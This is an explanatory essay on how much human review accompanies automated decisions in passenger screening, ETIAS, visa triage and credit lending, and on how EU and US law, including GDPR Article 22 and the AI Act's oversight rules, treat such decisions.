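A model that learns from past cases, but that analysts freeze and approve before use, may fall outside the ban as worded because it no longer changes by itself. But *A Directive altered beyond recognition* also quotes the Court's objection that people can't effectively challenge a result in court if nobody can understand why a program flagged them. The reviewer has much the same problem. He can assess a match with a rule about cash tickets by asking why the traveller paid cash, but a score of 0.83 from a model with thousands of inputs gives him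 nothing to investigate. A frozen model would probably be acceptable only if people could understand why it gave a particular score.

The Court also wanted passengers to understand the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to sue, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. It is hard to see how an agency can explain the criteria that well without revealing them. A passenger who is told only that the agency considers "booking behaviour" can't judge whether the profile was discriminatory, but a smuggler who learned about the rule on cash tickets would pay by card.

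According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), countries may not collect passenger data on flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Screening fewer passengers reduces the number of false flags, which human review cannot do. If the software wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent passengers, screening a million fewer of them spares 5,000 people a review.

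None of these safeguards helps with false negatives, because reviewers see only the hits. If the software misses ten targets in a million travellers, nobody in the unit opens those ten files. Reviewers who clear at least five out of six hits may also come to expect the next one to be false, like officers at a gate who rarely meet an impostor.

### ETIAS

The EU plans to use the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) to screen visitors who don't need a visa. They will apply online before travelling to any of 30 European countries, much as visitors to the United States do with its ESTA scheme.

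ETIAS was still not operating in late 2026. The EU first planned to launch it in November 2023 but has repeatedly postponed it, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. The EU also missed its late 2026 target. Long queues and technical problems with the Entry/Exit System added to the uncertainty, according to Donmez's *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (2026). Von der Leyen has since announced a 2027 launch, but the Commission says it will set a date only once all conditions are met, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*. Poland expects the system to start between April and June.

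According to the Austrian tourist office's page *ETIAS* on austria.info, applicants will give their parents' first names, their education and their occupation, as well as a passport number. They will also have to declare criminal convictions, travel to war zones and any recent order to leave a country. Software will process the forms, and most people should have an answer within minutes. Applications that need manual checks will take longer.

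Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) considers what the PNR judgment implies for ETIAS. The judgment interprets a different law, but it rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to ETIAS. A profile based on occupation and education could easily disadvantage particular ethnic groups without mentioning ethnicity, so the Court's ban on indirect discrimination may matter more for ETIAS than for airline bookings.

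The number of manual checks could be large even if the software clears nearly everyone. If 30 million people applied in a year and the software cleared 96% of them, 1.2 million applications would need manual review. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 300 full-time reviewers. Spread over 30 countries, this seems manageable, but applications will probably peak before the summer holidays.

An authorisation doesn't guarantee entry, since border officers still check travellers when they arrive. Someone who can't get an authorisation won't reach those officers, so the decision on her application is what keeps her out.

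### Visa triage

Visa officers can grant or refuse applications. *Triage* software sorts the applications before an officer opens them, sending some for a quick check and others for a long one. Because the software does not refuse applications itself, it is easy to describe as an administrative aid.

The UK stopped using algorithms for immigration triage after claimants began legal action to have the tools disclosed and tested for bias, Chatham House reported in a paper written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The authorities denied that the tools were biased. The withdrawal doesn't prove them wrong, since a government may drop a tool for other reasons, such as the cost of defending it. But the case shows why disclosure matters, since applicants can't tell whether they were treated fairly unless they can see the tool's criteria and results.

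Triage can produce biased results even if every officer is scrupulous. A hypothetical visa office gets 1,000 applications from each of two countries, and 100 in each group include false documents. The software rates the first country as low risk and the second as high risk because of a chance difference in an earlier year. Officers spend five minutes on each low-risk file and 40 on each high-risk one. They find 30 of the 100 false applications from the first country and 90 of the 100 from the second.

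At the end of the year, the office has refused 3% of applicants from the first country and 9% from the second. If it updates the software with these results, the second country will appear three times as risky, although the two groups were identical. Every refusal was correct, so an audit of the refused files would find nothing wrong. The bias comes from the 70 false applications from the first country that officers approved after a five-minute check. The office could discover this by checking a random sample of low-risk files for the full 40 minutes.

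The rating may also affect what officers look for. An officer who opens a high-risk file might ask for another six months of bank statements, which provide more chances to find a discrepancy. The applicant might then have to explain a 900-euro deposit that was a loan from her brother. An applicant with the same finances and a low-risk rating would never have to explain it.

### "An officer always decides"

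Governments usually answer criticism of these systems by saying that an officer is involved in the decision. Chatham House cites Australian officials who said that a human makes the final decision even when AI informs it. UK officials gave evidence that immigration authorities didn't use risk profiling to make solely automated decisions and kept a human in the loop.

The PNR figures offer some support for this position. Reviewers rejected at least five out of six of the software's hits. That reflects poorly on the software's accuracy, but it is the best evidence that the reviewers weren't simply approving whatever it produced. It doesn't prove that they cleared the right people, and officers in other systems may not check as thoroughly, because they may have less time and less freedom to disagree.

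Chatham House argues that human control protects people only if the officer has the expertise to judge the case, information that doesn't come from the AI, and real authority to reject its result. Asylum systems often fail to meet these conditions because many have too few resources, give decision-makers limited training and face political pressure.

Software can also make it harder for officers to disagree with its recommendations. For example, an immigration officer who receives 60 recommendations a day to take enforcement action, and spends five minutes on each, has one hour left in a six-hour day. She can accept a recommendation with one click, but rejecting one requires a written explanation that takes 15 minutes, so she has time for four rejections. If the tool is wrong about 12 people, she can correct only a third of the mistakes without working late or rushing other cases, even if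 she spots them all.

An agency might reasonably want officers to explain why they reject a system's recommendation, since this discourages careless or prejudiced overrides. ESMA similarly recommends that traders should have to make some effort to override a soft block. But that effort makes a harmful order less likely, while requiring immigration officers to explain rejections makes harmful action against an innocent person more likely. It would be fairer to require an explanation for whichever outcome hurts the person concerned, or for both outcomes.

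Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a computerised risk assessment to help decide whether to detain people awaiting an immigration hearing. According to researchers whom Chatham House cites, officials changed the tool's variables and weights to suit the policy of the day. Under the "no release" policy of Donald Trump's first term, the tool effectively could no longer recommend release, so an officer could release someone only by going against it. The recommendation no longer contained any information about the individual, because it would have been the same for everybody.

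A Dutch court also found that software used to detect welfare fraud violated the right to privacy, even though a person made the final decision. The software picked out welfare recipients, whom a person would then investigate. The government didn't give the court access to the system, so the court couldn't assess whether the intrusion was necessary and proportionate.

The governments' claim and the objection can both be true, because an officer may be free to decide each case on its merits while the software determines which people have to satisfy her. Someone the software wrongly flags may eventually get the right decision, but only after more questions and a longer wait than someone it did not flag.

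### Machines that may only approve

One response is to let software approve people but never refuse them. According to Chatham House, Canadian and Australian immigration authorities have both explored automating "positive" or "neutral" steps in visa processing. Their reasoning was partly legal. An approval doesn't harm applicants, so it gives them no reason to seek a review, which protects the government from lawsuits.

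Border gates already work much like this, and ETIAS and the hypothetical lender whose staff read every refusal would too. The advantages can be considerable. Suppose a visa office gets 100,000 applications a year and its officers have 20,000 hours to decide them, or 12 minutes each. If software approves 60,000 and the office keeps all its officers, they can spend 30 minutes on each of the remaining 40,000, giving the people most at risk of refusal a much better hearing.

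But the office may prefer to save money by cutting the officers' time to 5,000 hours, which leaves seven and a half minutes for each of the 40,000 files. If the officers still take 12 minutes per file, they will finish 25,000 and leave 15,000 people waiting at the end of the year. The office can still say that no machine has refused anyone, but an approval that arrives a month late is no use to an applicant who wanted to attend her sister's wedding.

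The slow queue also changes the mix of files that officers see. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants don't qualify for a visa, and the software approves 500 of them by mistake. The other 9,500 are in the slow queue, where they make up almost a quarter of the files instead of a tenth. An officer will reasonably become more suspicious, and she may treat the software's failure to approve someone as evidence against him, even though more than 30,000 of the people in the queue should get a visa.

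Some applicants may have to wait only because the software has little data on people like them. If it was trained on past approvals, its predictions will be most certain for frequent travellers from countries that send many applicants. A first-time traveller from a small country may be just as well qualified and still have to wait. If the predictions are less certain for some nationalities, the visa office can treat those applicants worse by making them wait longer, even if it refuses no more of them.

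Applicants whom the software passes over may find it difficult to complain, because nobody has refused them anything. If they never learn that they were passed over, they can't ask why. Chatham House pointed out that transparency rules often cover decisions "informed by" an algorithm without making clear whether that includes sorting applications.

Automatic approval has a drawback for the government too. No officer has looked at the 500 people whom the software approved by mistake, and a smuggler who works out what earns instant approval can coach his clients accordingly. The office could have officers check a random sample of approvals, including some before it issues the visa. With a 2% sample, they would read 1,200 files and could expect to find about ten mistakes, assuming they caught every mistake in the sample.

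A time limit would keep people in the slow queue from waiting indefinitely. ETIAS applicants whose cases take longer than a few minutes should have a decision within four days, according to austria.info. The authorities can extend this by up to 14 days if they need more information, or by up to 30 if they invite the applicant to an interview. But an officer who has fallen behind might meet the deadline by refusing people whose papers she hasn't finished reading. An agency could check for this by comparing the refusal rate on the last day before the deadline with the rate for similar cases decided earlier.

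## How lenders turn a credit score into a decision

Lenders commonly let software both approve and refuse applicants, and pass only the unclear cases to a person, whereas a visa office may let software approve people but never refuse them. The man who applied online for 8,000 euros reached a loan officer because his score was neither high nor low. People at two companies had already decided most of what she would see in his file before she opened it.

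### One application from start to finish

The applicant fills in a form with his income, rent and job. The lender then buys a score from a *credit bureau*, a company that collects records of people's contracts and payments from banks, phone companies and shops. Nobody at the bureau meets him or knows why he wants the money. Its staff decided, perhaps years ago, which records affect the score and by how much.

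*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the German research institute HIIG based on interviews with people in the industry, describes the usual process. The bank feeds the bureau's score into its own model, which calculates the risk of default and labels each application green, yellow or red. The bank immediately approves green applications and refuses red ones, while a risk analyst makes the final decision on yellow ones.

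The model's estimate describes a group of similar borrowers. If 110 of 1,000 past borrowers with details like the applicant's failed to repay, his estimated probability of default is 11%. Suppose the bank automatically approves anyone below 8% and refuses anyone above 14%. At 11%, he is a yellow case, neither approved nor refused automatically.

Banks also apply *policy rules*, which can stop an application whatever the estimate. For example, a bank might refuse anyone who has been in their job for less than six months, even if their probability of default is only 3%. HIIG found that German banks still rely mostly on fixed if-then rules, and that adaptive AI isn't yet widely used to check creditworthiness. Fixed rules make the process easier to explain, but they can be just as wrong about a particular person as a complicated model.

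Front-desk staff help customers apply and can see their scores, but they have no authority to decide clear cases. One adviser told HIIG that he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, but he asked a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually. This gave the parents a chance of getting the loan, whereas someone refused instantly online has no adviser to ask on their behalf.

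A credit-risk expert told the same researchers that humans make the decision "at the end of the day". That is true of the yellow cases, but in the green and red cases people chose only the rules and thresholds, before the applicant applied.

### Where the threshold comes from

A lender that cares only about its own money can work out the threshold from two amounts. Let *m* be its profit on a loan that the borrower repays, *L* its loss on a default, and *p* the probability of default. The expected profit from approving the loan is:

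(1 − *p*)*m* − *pL*

This is positive when *m* is greater than *p*(*m* + *L*), so the lender should approve when:

*p* < *m* ÷ (*m* + *L*)

If the lender earns 400 euros on a repaid loan and loses 3,600 on a default, the threshold is 400 ÷ 4,000, or a 10% chance of default. At that rate, the profit on nine repaid loans equals the loss on one default.

| Probability of default | Expected profit per loan |
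|---|---|
| 4% | €240 |
| 8% | €80 |
| 10% | €0 |
| 11% | −€40 |
| 14% | −€160 |

By this calculation, the bank would lose an average of 40 euros by lending to the man with an 11% risk of default. It still refers him to an officer because one more fact about him could easily move the estimate below 10%. A new fact is much less likely to move an applicant at 2% or 40% across that line. How far the referral band should extend above and below 10% depends partly on what a review costs.

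The threshold depends on the terms of the loan. If the bank charges more interest and earns 600 euros on a good loan, the threshold rises to 14.3% and the man qualifies, although higher repayments may also make him more likely to default. If he offers his car as security and this cuts the bank's loss to 1,600 euros, the threshold is 20%. The bank can therefore refuse him one loan and approve another, even if its estimate of his risk stays the same.

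This assumes the probabilities are right. If a recession raises the default rate of the 8% group to 12%, the bank loses an average of 80 euros per loan instead of earning 80. It will eventually find this out because it can see who stops paying, but it can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the model estimates a 15% default rate for a group whose true rate is 7%, the bank refuses everyone in the group and doesn't discover the error unless a reviewer approves some of them.

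### How much lending software decides alone

Upstart, which sells automated lending, gives the most precise recent figure. Upstart (2026), whose models more than 100 US banks and credit unions use, claims that it fully automated 91% of the loans made through its platform in the second quarter of 2026, and counted 558,014 loans in that quarter. In November, Upstart (2026) repeated that the share was "more than 90%" and reported 574,089 loans for the third quarter.

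The percentage covers only loans that people received, so it doesn't show whether staff or software refused the other applicants. Consider two hypothetical lenders, each with 1,000 applicants. At both, software approves 182 people and staff approve another 18, so both can report that they automated 91% of their 200 loans. But at the first lender, staff read the other 818 files and refused 800 of them, while at the second, software refused those 800.

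Upstart also publishes a conversion rate, the share of genuine rate inquiries that end in a loan, which was 19.7% in the second quarter. Some of the people behind the other inquiries will have disliked the offer or found a better one, and the figures don't separate them from people Upstart's software turned down. Upstart's definition of "fully automated" rules out only human involvement that Upstart requires. For car loans and home-equity credit, the definition covers the process only up to approval, because some jurisdictions require a person to act before the borrower gets the money.

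Automation varies a lot by type of loan. Upstart said in its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that just over a quarter of its home loans were fully automated. The overall figure of 91% therefore probably reflects small personal loans, where there is no property to check and a reviewer's time would use up more of the profit. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to mortgages or to the German banks in HIIG's study, where several employees usually handle an application at different stages.

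### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA, the German bureau from the Court of Justice case on credit scores, replaced a scoring method that used about 250 pieces of data with one that uses 12 criteria. The change affects nearly every adult in Germany, since the bureau holds data on about 68 million people.

Each criterion earns points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999. SCHUFA advertises the result as the world's first completely transparent credit score, and emphasises that applicants and companies now see the same number. According to a client alert on Mondaq by the law firm PwC Legal, consumers previously got a general score while lenders used separate ones for their own industries, so an applicant could have checked a score that no lender had used to assess her.

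The alert also gives the points for the heaviest criterion, payment defaults:

| Payment record | Points |
|---|---|
| No defaults | 264 |
| Default settled two years ago | 152 |
| Default settled one year ago | 135 |
| Default just settled | 100 |
| Default still unsettled | No score at all |

People can use these numbers to find certain mistakes. A woman who settled an old phone bill 14 months ago should have 135 points, so if her breakdown gives her 100, the bureau probably has the wrong date. For a borrower who has never missed a payment, 100 points would suggest that somebody else's debt is in her file and has lowered her score by 164 points. Either woman can take her breakdown to a loan officer, who has the same total on his screen. If the score were a single percentage based on 250 pieces of data, neither the borrower nor the officer would know where to look for the mistake.

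The reform also removed a penalty for shopping around. SCHUFA now counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one, so someone who asks five banks for offers in a fortnight loses no more points than someone who asks one.

But an applicant can't judge whether the criteria are good by checking the addition. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* warns that the score reflects someone's past contracts and is not an assessment of their finances. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, includes the case of a man who complained to a consumer advice centre that he had 695 points despite having no debts and more than 300,000 euros in available funds. The bureau may well have added his points correctly, but whether 695 is fair depends on how often people with his contract history default, which he can't work out from his own breakdown.

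Biallo reports that SCHUFA has said its criteria don't include age, sex, origin or name. Young people can still score lower, because the bureau awards points for how long someone has had things such as a credit card. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as risks. Another complainant objected to having to hold a credit card for more than 15 years, a standard a 22-year-old could meet only by getting a card at age seven. People with short histories may default more often, which would give the bureau a reason to count them, but the effect on young applicants is much the same as if it counted age.

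Finding an error doesn't guarantee a correction either. One man disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he provided an official certificate at his own expense, and didn't tell him where the wrong date had come from. Advice centres collected these cases between March and May 2026 because they were striking, and vzbv cautions that they don't show how common such problems are. vzbv expects a new section of Germany's data protection act, which applies from November 2026, to strengthen people's rights over credit scores.

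The lender's part of the process can also remain as obscure as before. An applicant can now confirm that her score is 695, but she may never learn that the bank refuses everyone below 700, or that the bank's own model gave her a lower rating because of something that isn't in SCHUFA's file.

### Reasons for a refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which sets out the details, a US lender that turns someone down must send an *adverse action notice* with its reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes Congress's aim in 1976, which was that people should learn, for example, that the lender refused them because they had recently changed jobs or already owed too much. If the lender used a credit score, it must also list the main factors that lowered the score.

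The lender has to give its specific, principal reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that it can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. It also can't avoid the duty by treating a request as a casual inquiry. Under the official commentary of the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a lender has refused an application if it evaluates someone's information and tells her it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

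The CFPB issued two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, on how the duty to give reasons for a refusal applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. Under *Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender that picks reasons from the checklist on the official sample form complies only if they are specific and are the principal reasons for the refusal. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty survives because the circulars only interpreted the law. Diane Thompson of the NCLC, a centre for consumer lawyers, pointed out that companies that ignore the law can still face private lawsuits.

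The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The most important for automated scoring abolishes liability for *disparate impact*, under which a lender could be discriminating if a neutral-looking criterion disadvantaged one protected group more than others. Under the new text, such a criterion breaks the rule only if it is a proxy designed or applied with the intention of favouring or harming a group, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

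A refused applicant may therefore still learn that "length of residence" counted against her, but she can do less with the information. If the criterion excludes far more people from her ethnic group, she has to show that somebody intended that result. The change may not be final everywhere. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported in August that a court challenge to the rule was continuing and that Illinois had enacted its own disparate impact standard for credit decisions. Colorado has since adopted AI rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

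European law is moving closer to the American rule on reasons. The EU AI Act's requirements for credit scoring are due to apply from 2 December 2027. Under the Act, the Polish news site Dziennik.pl notes, it may not be enough for a bank to tell a customer that he failed its "internal criteria". He may need to know which facts mattered most and how to correct a mistake.

### Why a list of factors may not reveal a mistake

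A truthful notice can still be little use for finding an error. Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Someone who has lived in the same flat for 20 years will suspect a mistake, but someone who moved in three years ago, and whose file wrongly lists four months, will probably assume that the lender wanted longer. To find the error, she needs to know what figure the lender used and who supplied it.

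The reasons in a notice are more useful when the factor is a plain yes or no. A woman who has never been bankrupt will know at once that something is wrong if her notice gives "bankruptcy" as a reason.

The choice of principal reason also depends on a comparison that the applicant never sees. Suppose she gets 10 of a possible 70 points for length of residence and 40 of a possible 80 for card debt. Compared with a perfect score, she is 60 points short on residence and 40 short on debt, so residence is the main reason. But if the lender compares her with a typical approved borrower who gets 25 for residence and 75 for debt, she is 15 points short on residence and 35 short on debt, so debt is the main reason. A lender could honestly give her either reason, but the difference matters to her because she can pay off a card within months, while she can only wait for her length of residence to grow.

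The points in this example can at least be added together, but in a machine-learning model, card debt might matter only for people who have recently changed jobs. If an applicant has card debt and a new job, there is no single correct way to split the effect on the score between the two, and two explanation methods may rank them differently.

A list of the factors behind a credit decision can't include anything the model left out. A parent on leave might be given the reason "insufficient income". The income figure is accurate, and the model did rely on it, but her salary will return to normal in three months and the model had no input for that.

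### What a loan officer can add

Suppose an applicant's income has fallen from 3,000 euros a month to 1,800, and the model estimates her probability of default at 13%. On the earlier figures, the bank would expect to lose 120 euros on the loan. A loan officer can ask her about the fall in income. She shows the officer a letter from her employer with the date she will return to work, and evidence of savings that cover the repayments until then. If her true probability of default is 6%, the bank would expect to make 160 euros, and refusing the loan would leave both her and the bank worse off.

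According to HIIG, a standard assessment also overlooks property that could serve as security. An officer can also catch data about the wrong person, which Dziennik.pl lists among the possible faults in a model's inputs. A date of birth is often enough to show that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

The officer helps in these cases because she has a fact that the model lacked, but she can do harm when she reacts to a fact it has already counted. Suppose an applicant made two late payments last year, which raised his estimated risk from 5% to 9%. The officer notices the payments, decides that he is riskier than the estimate suggests and refuses him. She has penalised him twice for the same payments, and the bank has given up a loan that would have earned it 40 euros on average. She makes the opposite mistake if a steady job reassures her when the model has already counted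 it in his favour.

To avoid this, she has to know what went into the score. HIIG found that some bank employees weren't sure whether their system used fixed rules or AI, or what its limits were. It warned that such staff may accept the system's recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much. SCHUFA's short list helps a little, because an officer who knows that the bureau's score covers past contracts can see that 300,000 euros in savings is new information, unless the bank's own model has already counted it.

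Officers also bring in things that should not count, such as the prejudice HIIG mentions against people in certain life circumstances. An officer who thinks single parents are unreliable might refuse one, then approve a married applicant with identical figures. Removing the officer wouldn't necessarily remove the prejudice, since a model can treat a group worse based on its members' postcodes or how often they move house. A bank can test the model for this by running thousands of files through it, but an officer's prejudice may take years of decisions to become visible.

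HIIG's interviews are good evidence that bank staff make exceptions and value being able to. They can't show how often the exceptions turn out well, which would take experiments or repayment records. They also don't show which applicants get exceptions. An applicant who can explain his situation clearly to an adviser has a better chance than one who is shy, speaks poor German or applies online, even if their reasons for a bad month are equally good.

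## What the law counts as a human decision

Someone refused credit online by software has no bank adviser who can ask a colleague to review the file, but in the EU they may still have a legal right to reach a person. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, and the EU AI Act will require companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee and overrule them. Neither law sets a minimum time for reading a file, so courts and regulators have to work out how much a person must do before a decision counts as that person's own.

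### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judgment on SCHUFA's credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right as a ban. A lender can therefore break the rule even if no applicant ever objects. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- There is a *decision*. The Court gave the word a broad meaning, which includes any measure with a significant effect on someone.
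- The decision rests "solely on automated processing". This includes *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict what she will do.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a solely automated decision, so the instant refusal of an 8,000-euro loan clearly counts as one. Opening a border gate without an officer's involvement probably does too, since it lets someone into the country. If the gate stays shut, the traveller goes to an officer, who decides.

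Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person signs off on it. A lender couldn't avoid this by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal, because the guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers the relevant data. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and neither of the CJEU's two judgments on credit scoring settles how much review is enough.

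### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An online lender would probably rely on the contract, and a border agency would probably rely on a law.

The meaning of "necessary" is open to argument. The hypothetical lender with 20,000 applications a day could have people review its larger loans, so it would struggle to show that automation is necessary for an 8,000-euro loan. It would have a better case for automating decisions on very small loans or card payments.

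A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must also provide these rights. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, face further restrictions.

In many cases, then, the law allows software to refuse people first and requires a person to get involved only if the applicant asks. The lender would need 200 reviewers to read all 6,000 of its daily refusals, but if 2% of those applicants asked for a review, four reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each file. The lender saves money because most people don't ask, and some of them may not know that they can.

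### When the score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

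If the Court had accepted this, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank makes the final decision but generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The bureau knows, but it would have owed OQ no explanation because it hadn't decided anything.

The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. A bureau whose scores are used this way needs one of the exceptions. Only one national law, a German statute, might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The German court seriously doubted that the statute complied with EU law, and the CJEU left that question for it to decide.

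The ruling depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, not on whether someone at the lender signs the refusal. If a loan officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the credit bureau may have made a solely automated decision before she opened the file, even though nothing takes effect until she acts. Involving a loan officer therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

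This is awkward for the bureau because its legal duties depend on how lenders use its scores. A score of 695 could count as a decision if a bank refuses everyone below 700, but only as information if a bank treats it as one factor among many. The bureau could use its contracts to limit how much lenders rely on the score, but it would need their records to know whether they complied.

### What the applicant can find out

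A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, the company that had assessed her, then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but she was still trying to enforce that ruling when her case reached the CJEU.

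In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It also can't refuse by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

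The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell an applicant how far different data would have changed the result. This could help the woman whose file wrongly listed four months at her address instead of three years. If the lender told her it would have approved her with two years at her address rather than four months, she would immediately see that the four months was wrong.

Such an explanation may still be incomplete. A man with an 11% risk of default might get below the 10% threshold by paying off 900 euros of card debt or by staying in his job for another six months. If the lender mentions only the job, he may wait six months when he could have paid off the debt in one month.

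If a company believes that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access in these cases.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the woman to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check what the company told her. The CJEU required an explanation she could understand, which may not be enough for her to check that it is true. Loan officers are in an even weaker position, because their bank generally lacks the details behind a bureau's score and the right to an explanation belongs to the applicant.

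### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically blocking drivers' accounts, according to a statement by the authority quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands.

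PPC Land reported that Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that the systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low ratings. According to CNIL, the authority treated these blocks as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The blocks affected drivers significantly because blocked drivers couldn't earn money on the platform. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers about the automated decisions.

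Uber said that it would appeal and that it had dropped the policies years ago, according to Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). Uber also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, according to a report carried by Euronext. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation.

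Even in Uber's version of events, the later human review did not prevent the temporary suspension. Restoring a driver's account after two days does not replace the income lost during the suspension. By the same reasoning, a bank that automatically freezes a customer's account on Friday and has someone review it on Monday has probably made a solely automated decision on Friday. If this part of the ruling is upheld on appeal, it could be a problem for companies that rely on later review to satisfy Article 22.

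The fine is less informative about reviewers who approve everything, because the authority found no human involvement in these decisions. The case did not directly test whether a clerk who spent three seconds on each decision would have been enough. A company that responded by hiring such clerks would have to persuade a regulator that they could change the outcome, which would be difficult if its records showed 4,000 confirmations and no overrides.

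### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates how companies design AI systems, while Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the decisions companies make with those systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring, so that people can effectively oversee them. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a loan officer.

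| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean in lending |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | She knows that the score leaves out savings, and sees that refusals have doubled since yesterday |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may be accepting scores without checking them |
| Interpret the output correctly | She reads 11% as the default rate of similar borrowers, not as a fact about this man |
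| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can approve an application that the software labelled red |
| Stop the system safely | She can halt automatic refusals and have new applications wait for staff |

The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so their required extent is open to dispute. The duty on automation bias seems the weakest, because an officer can be fully aware of the bias and still follow a wrong score. A provider might add a warning to the manual and claim to have met this duty.

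The provider also can't control what happens at the bank. It can give the officer an override button, but her manager can make her afraid to use it by questioning every override. Article 14 covers this only in part, by letting the provider build some safeguards into the system and identify others for the *deployer* (the organisation using the system) to put in place.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods that range from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. An assessor can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists, but would have to give officers wrong scores and observe them to find out whether they press it.

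The power to stop a system also depends on staffing, because an officer alone on duty may keep faulty border gates running to avoid an unmanageable queue.

### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, such as a camera system that searches a watchlist for the faces of people walking past. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule concerns identification, so it doesn't seem to cover a gate that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport.

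If each officer wrongly confirms 20 out of 100 false matches, two officers working independently will both confirm only about four, but if the second always agrees with the first, they will both confirm all 20. The preamble to the Act, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that having the system log the two checks automatically could be enough. Such a log wouldn't prove that the second officer reached her own view unless the system also hid the first officer's answer from her.

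Border control, law enforcement, migration and asylum are exempt from the two-person rule only where EU or national law considers a second check disproportionate.

A small crossing may have one officer on duty at night, and a traveller might have to wait an hour for a second, so there is a practical case for dropping the two-person requirement. But a false match at a border can lead officers to question or detain an innocent person, and gallery searches produce far more false matches for some groups than for others. The preamble allows the two people to work for different organisations, so a country could have a second officer check the pictures remotely instead of dropping the requirement.

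### Which systems, and from when

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including credit assessment, biometrics and migration. The migration entries cover software that assesses the risk a traveller poses or helps examine visa applications. Algorithmic trading isn't on the list, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it.

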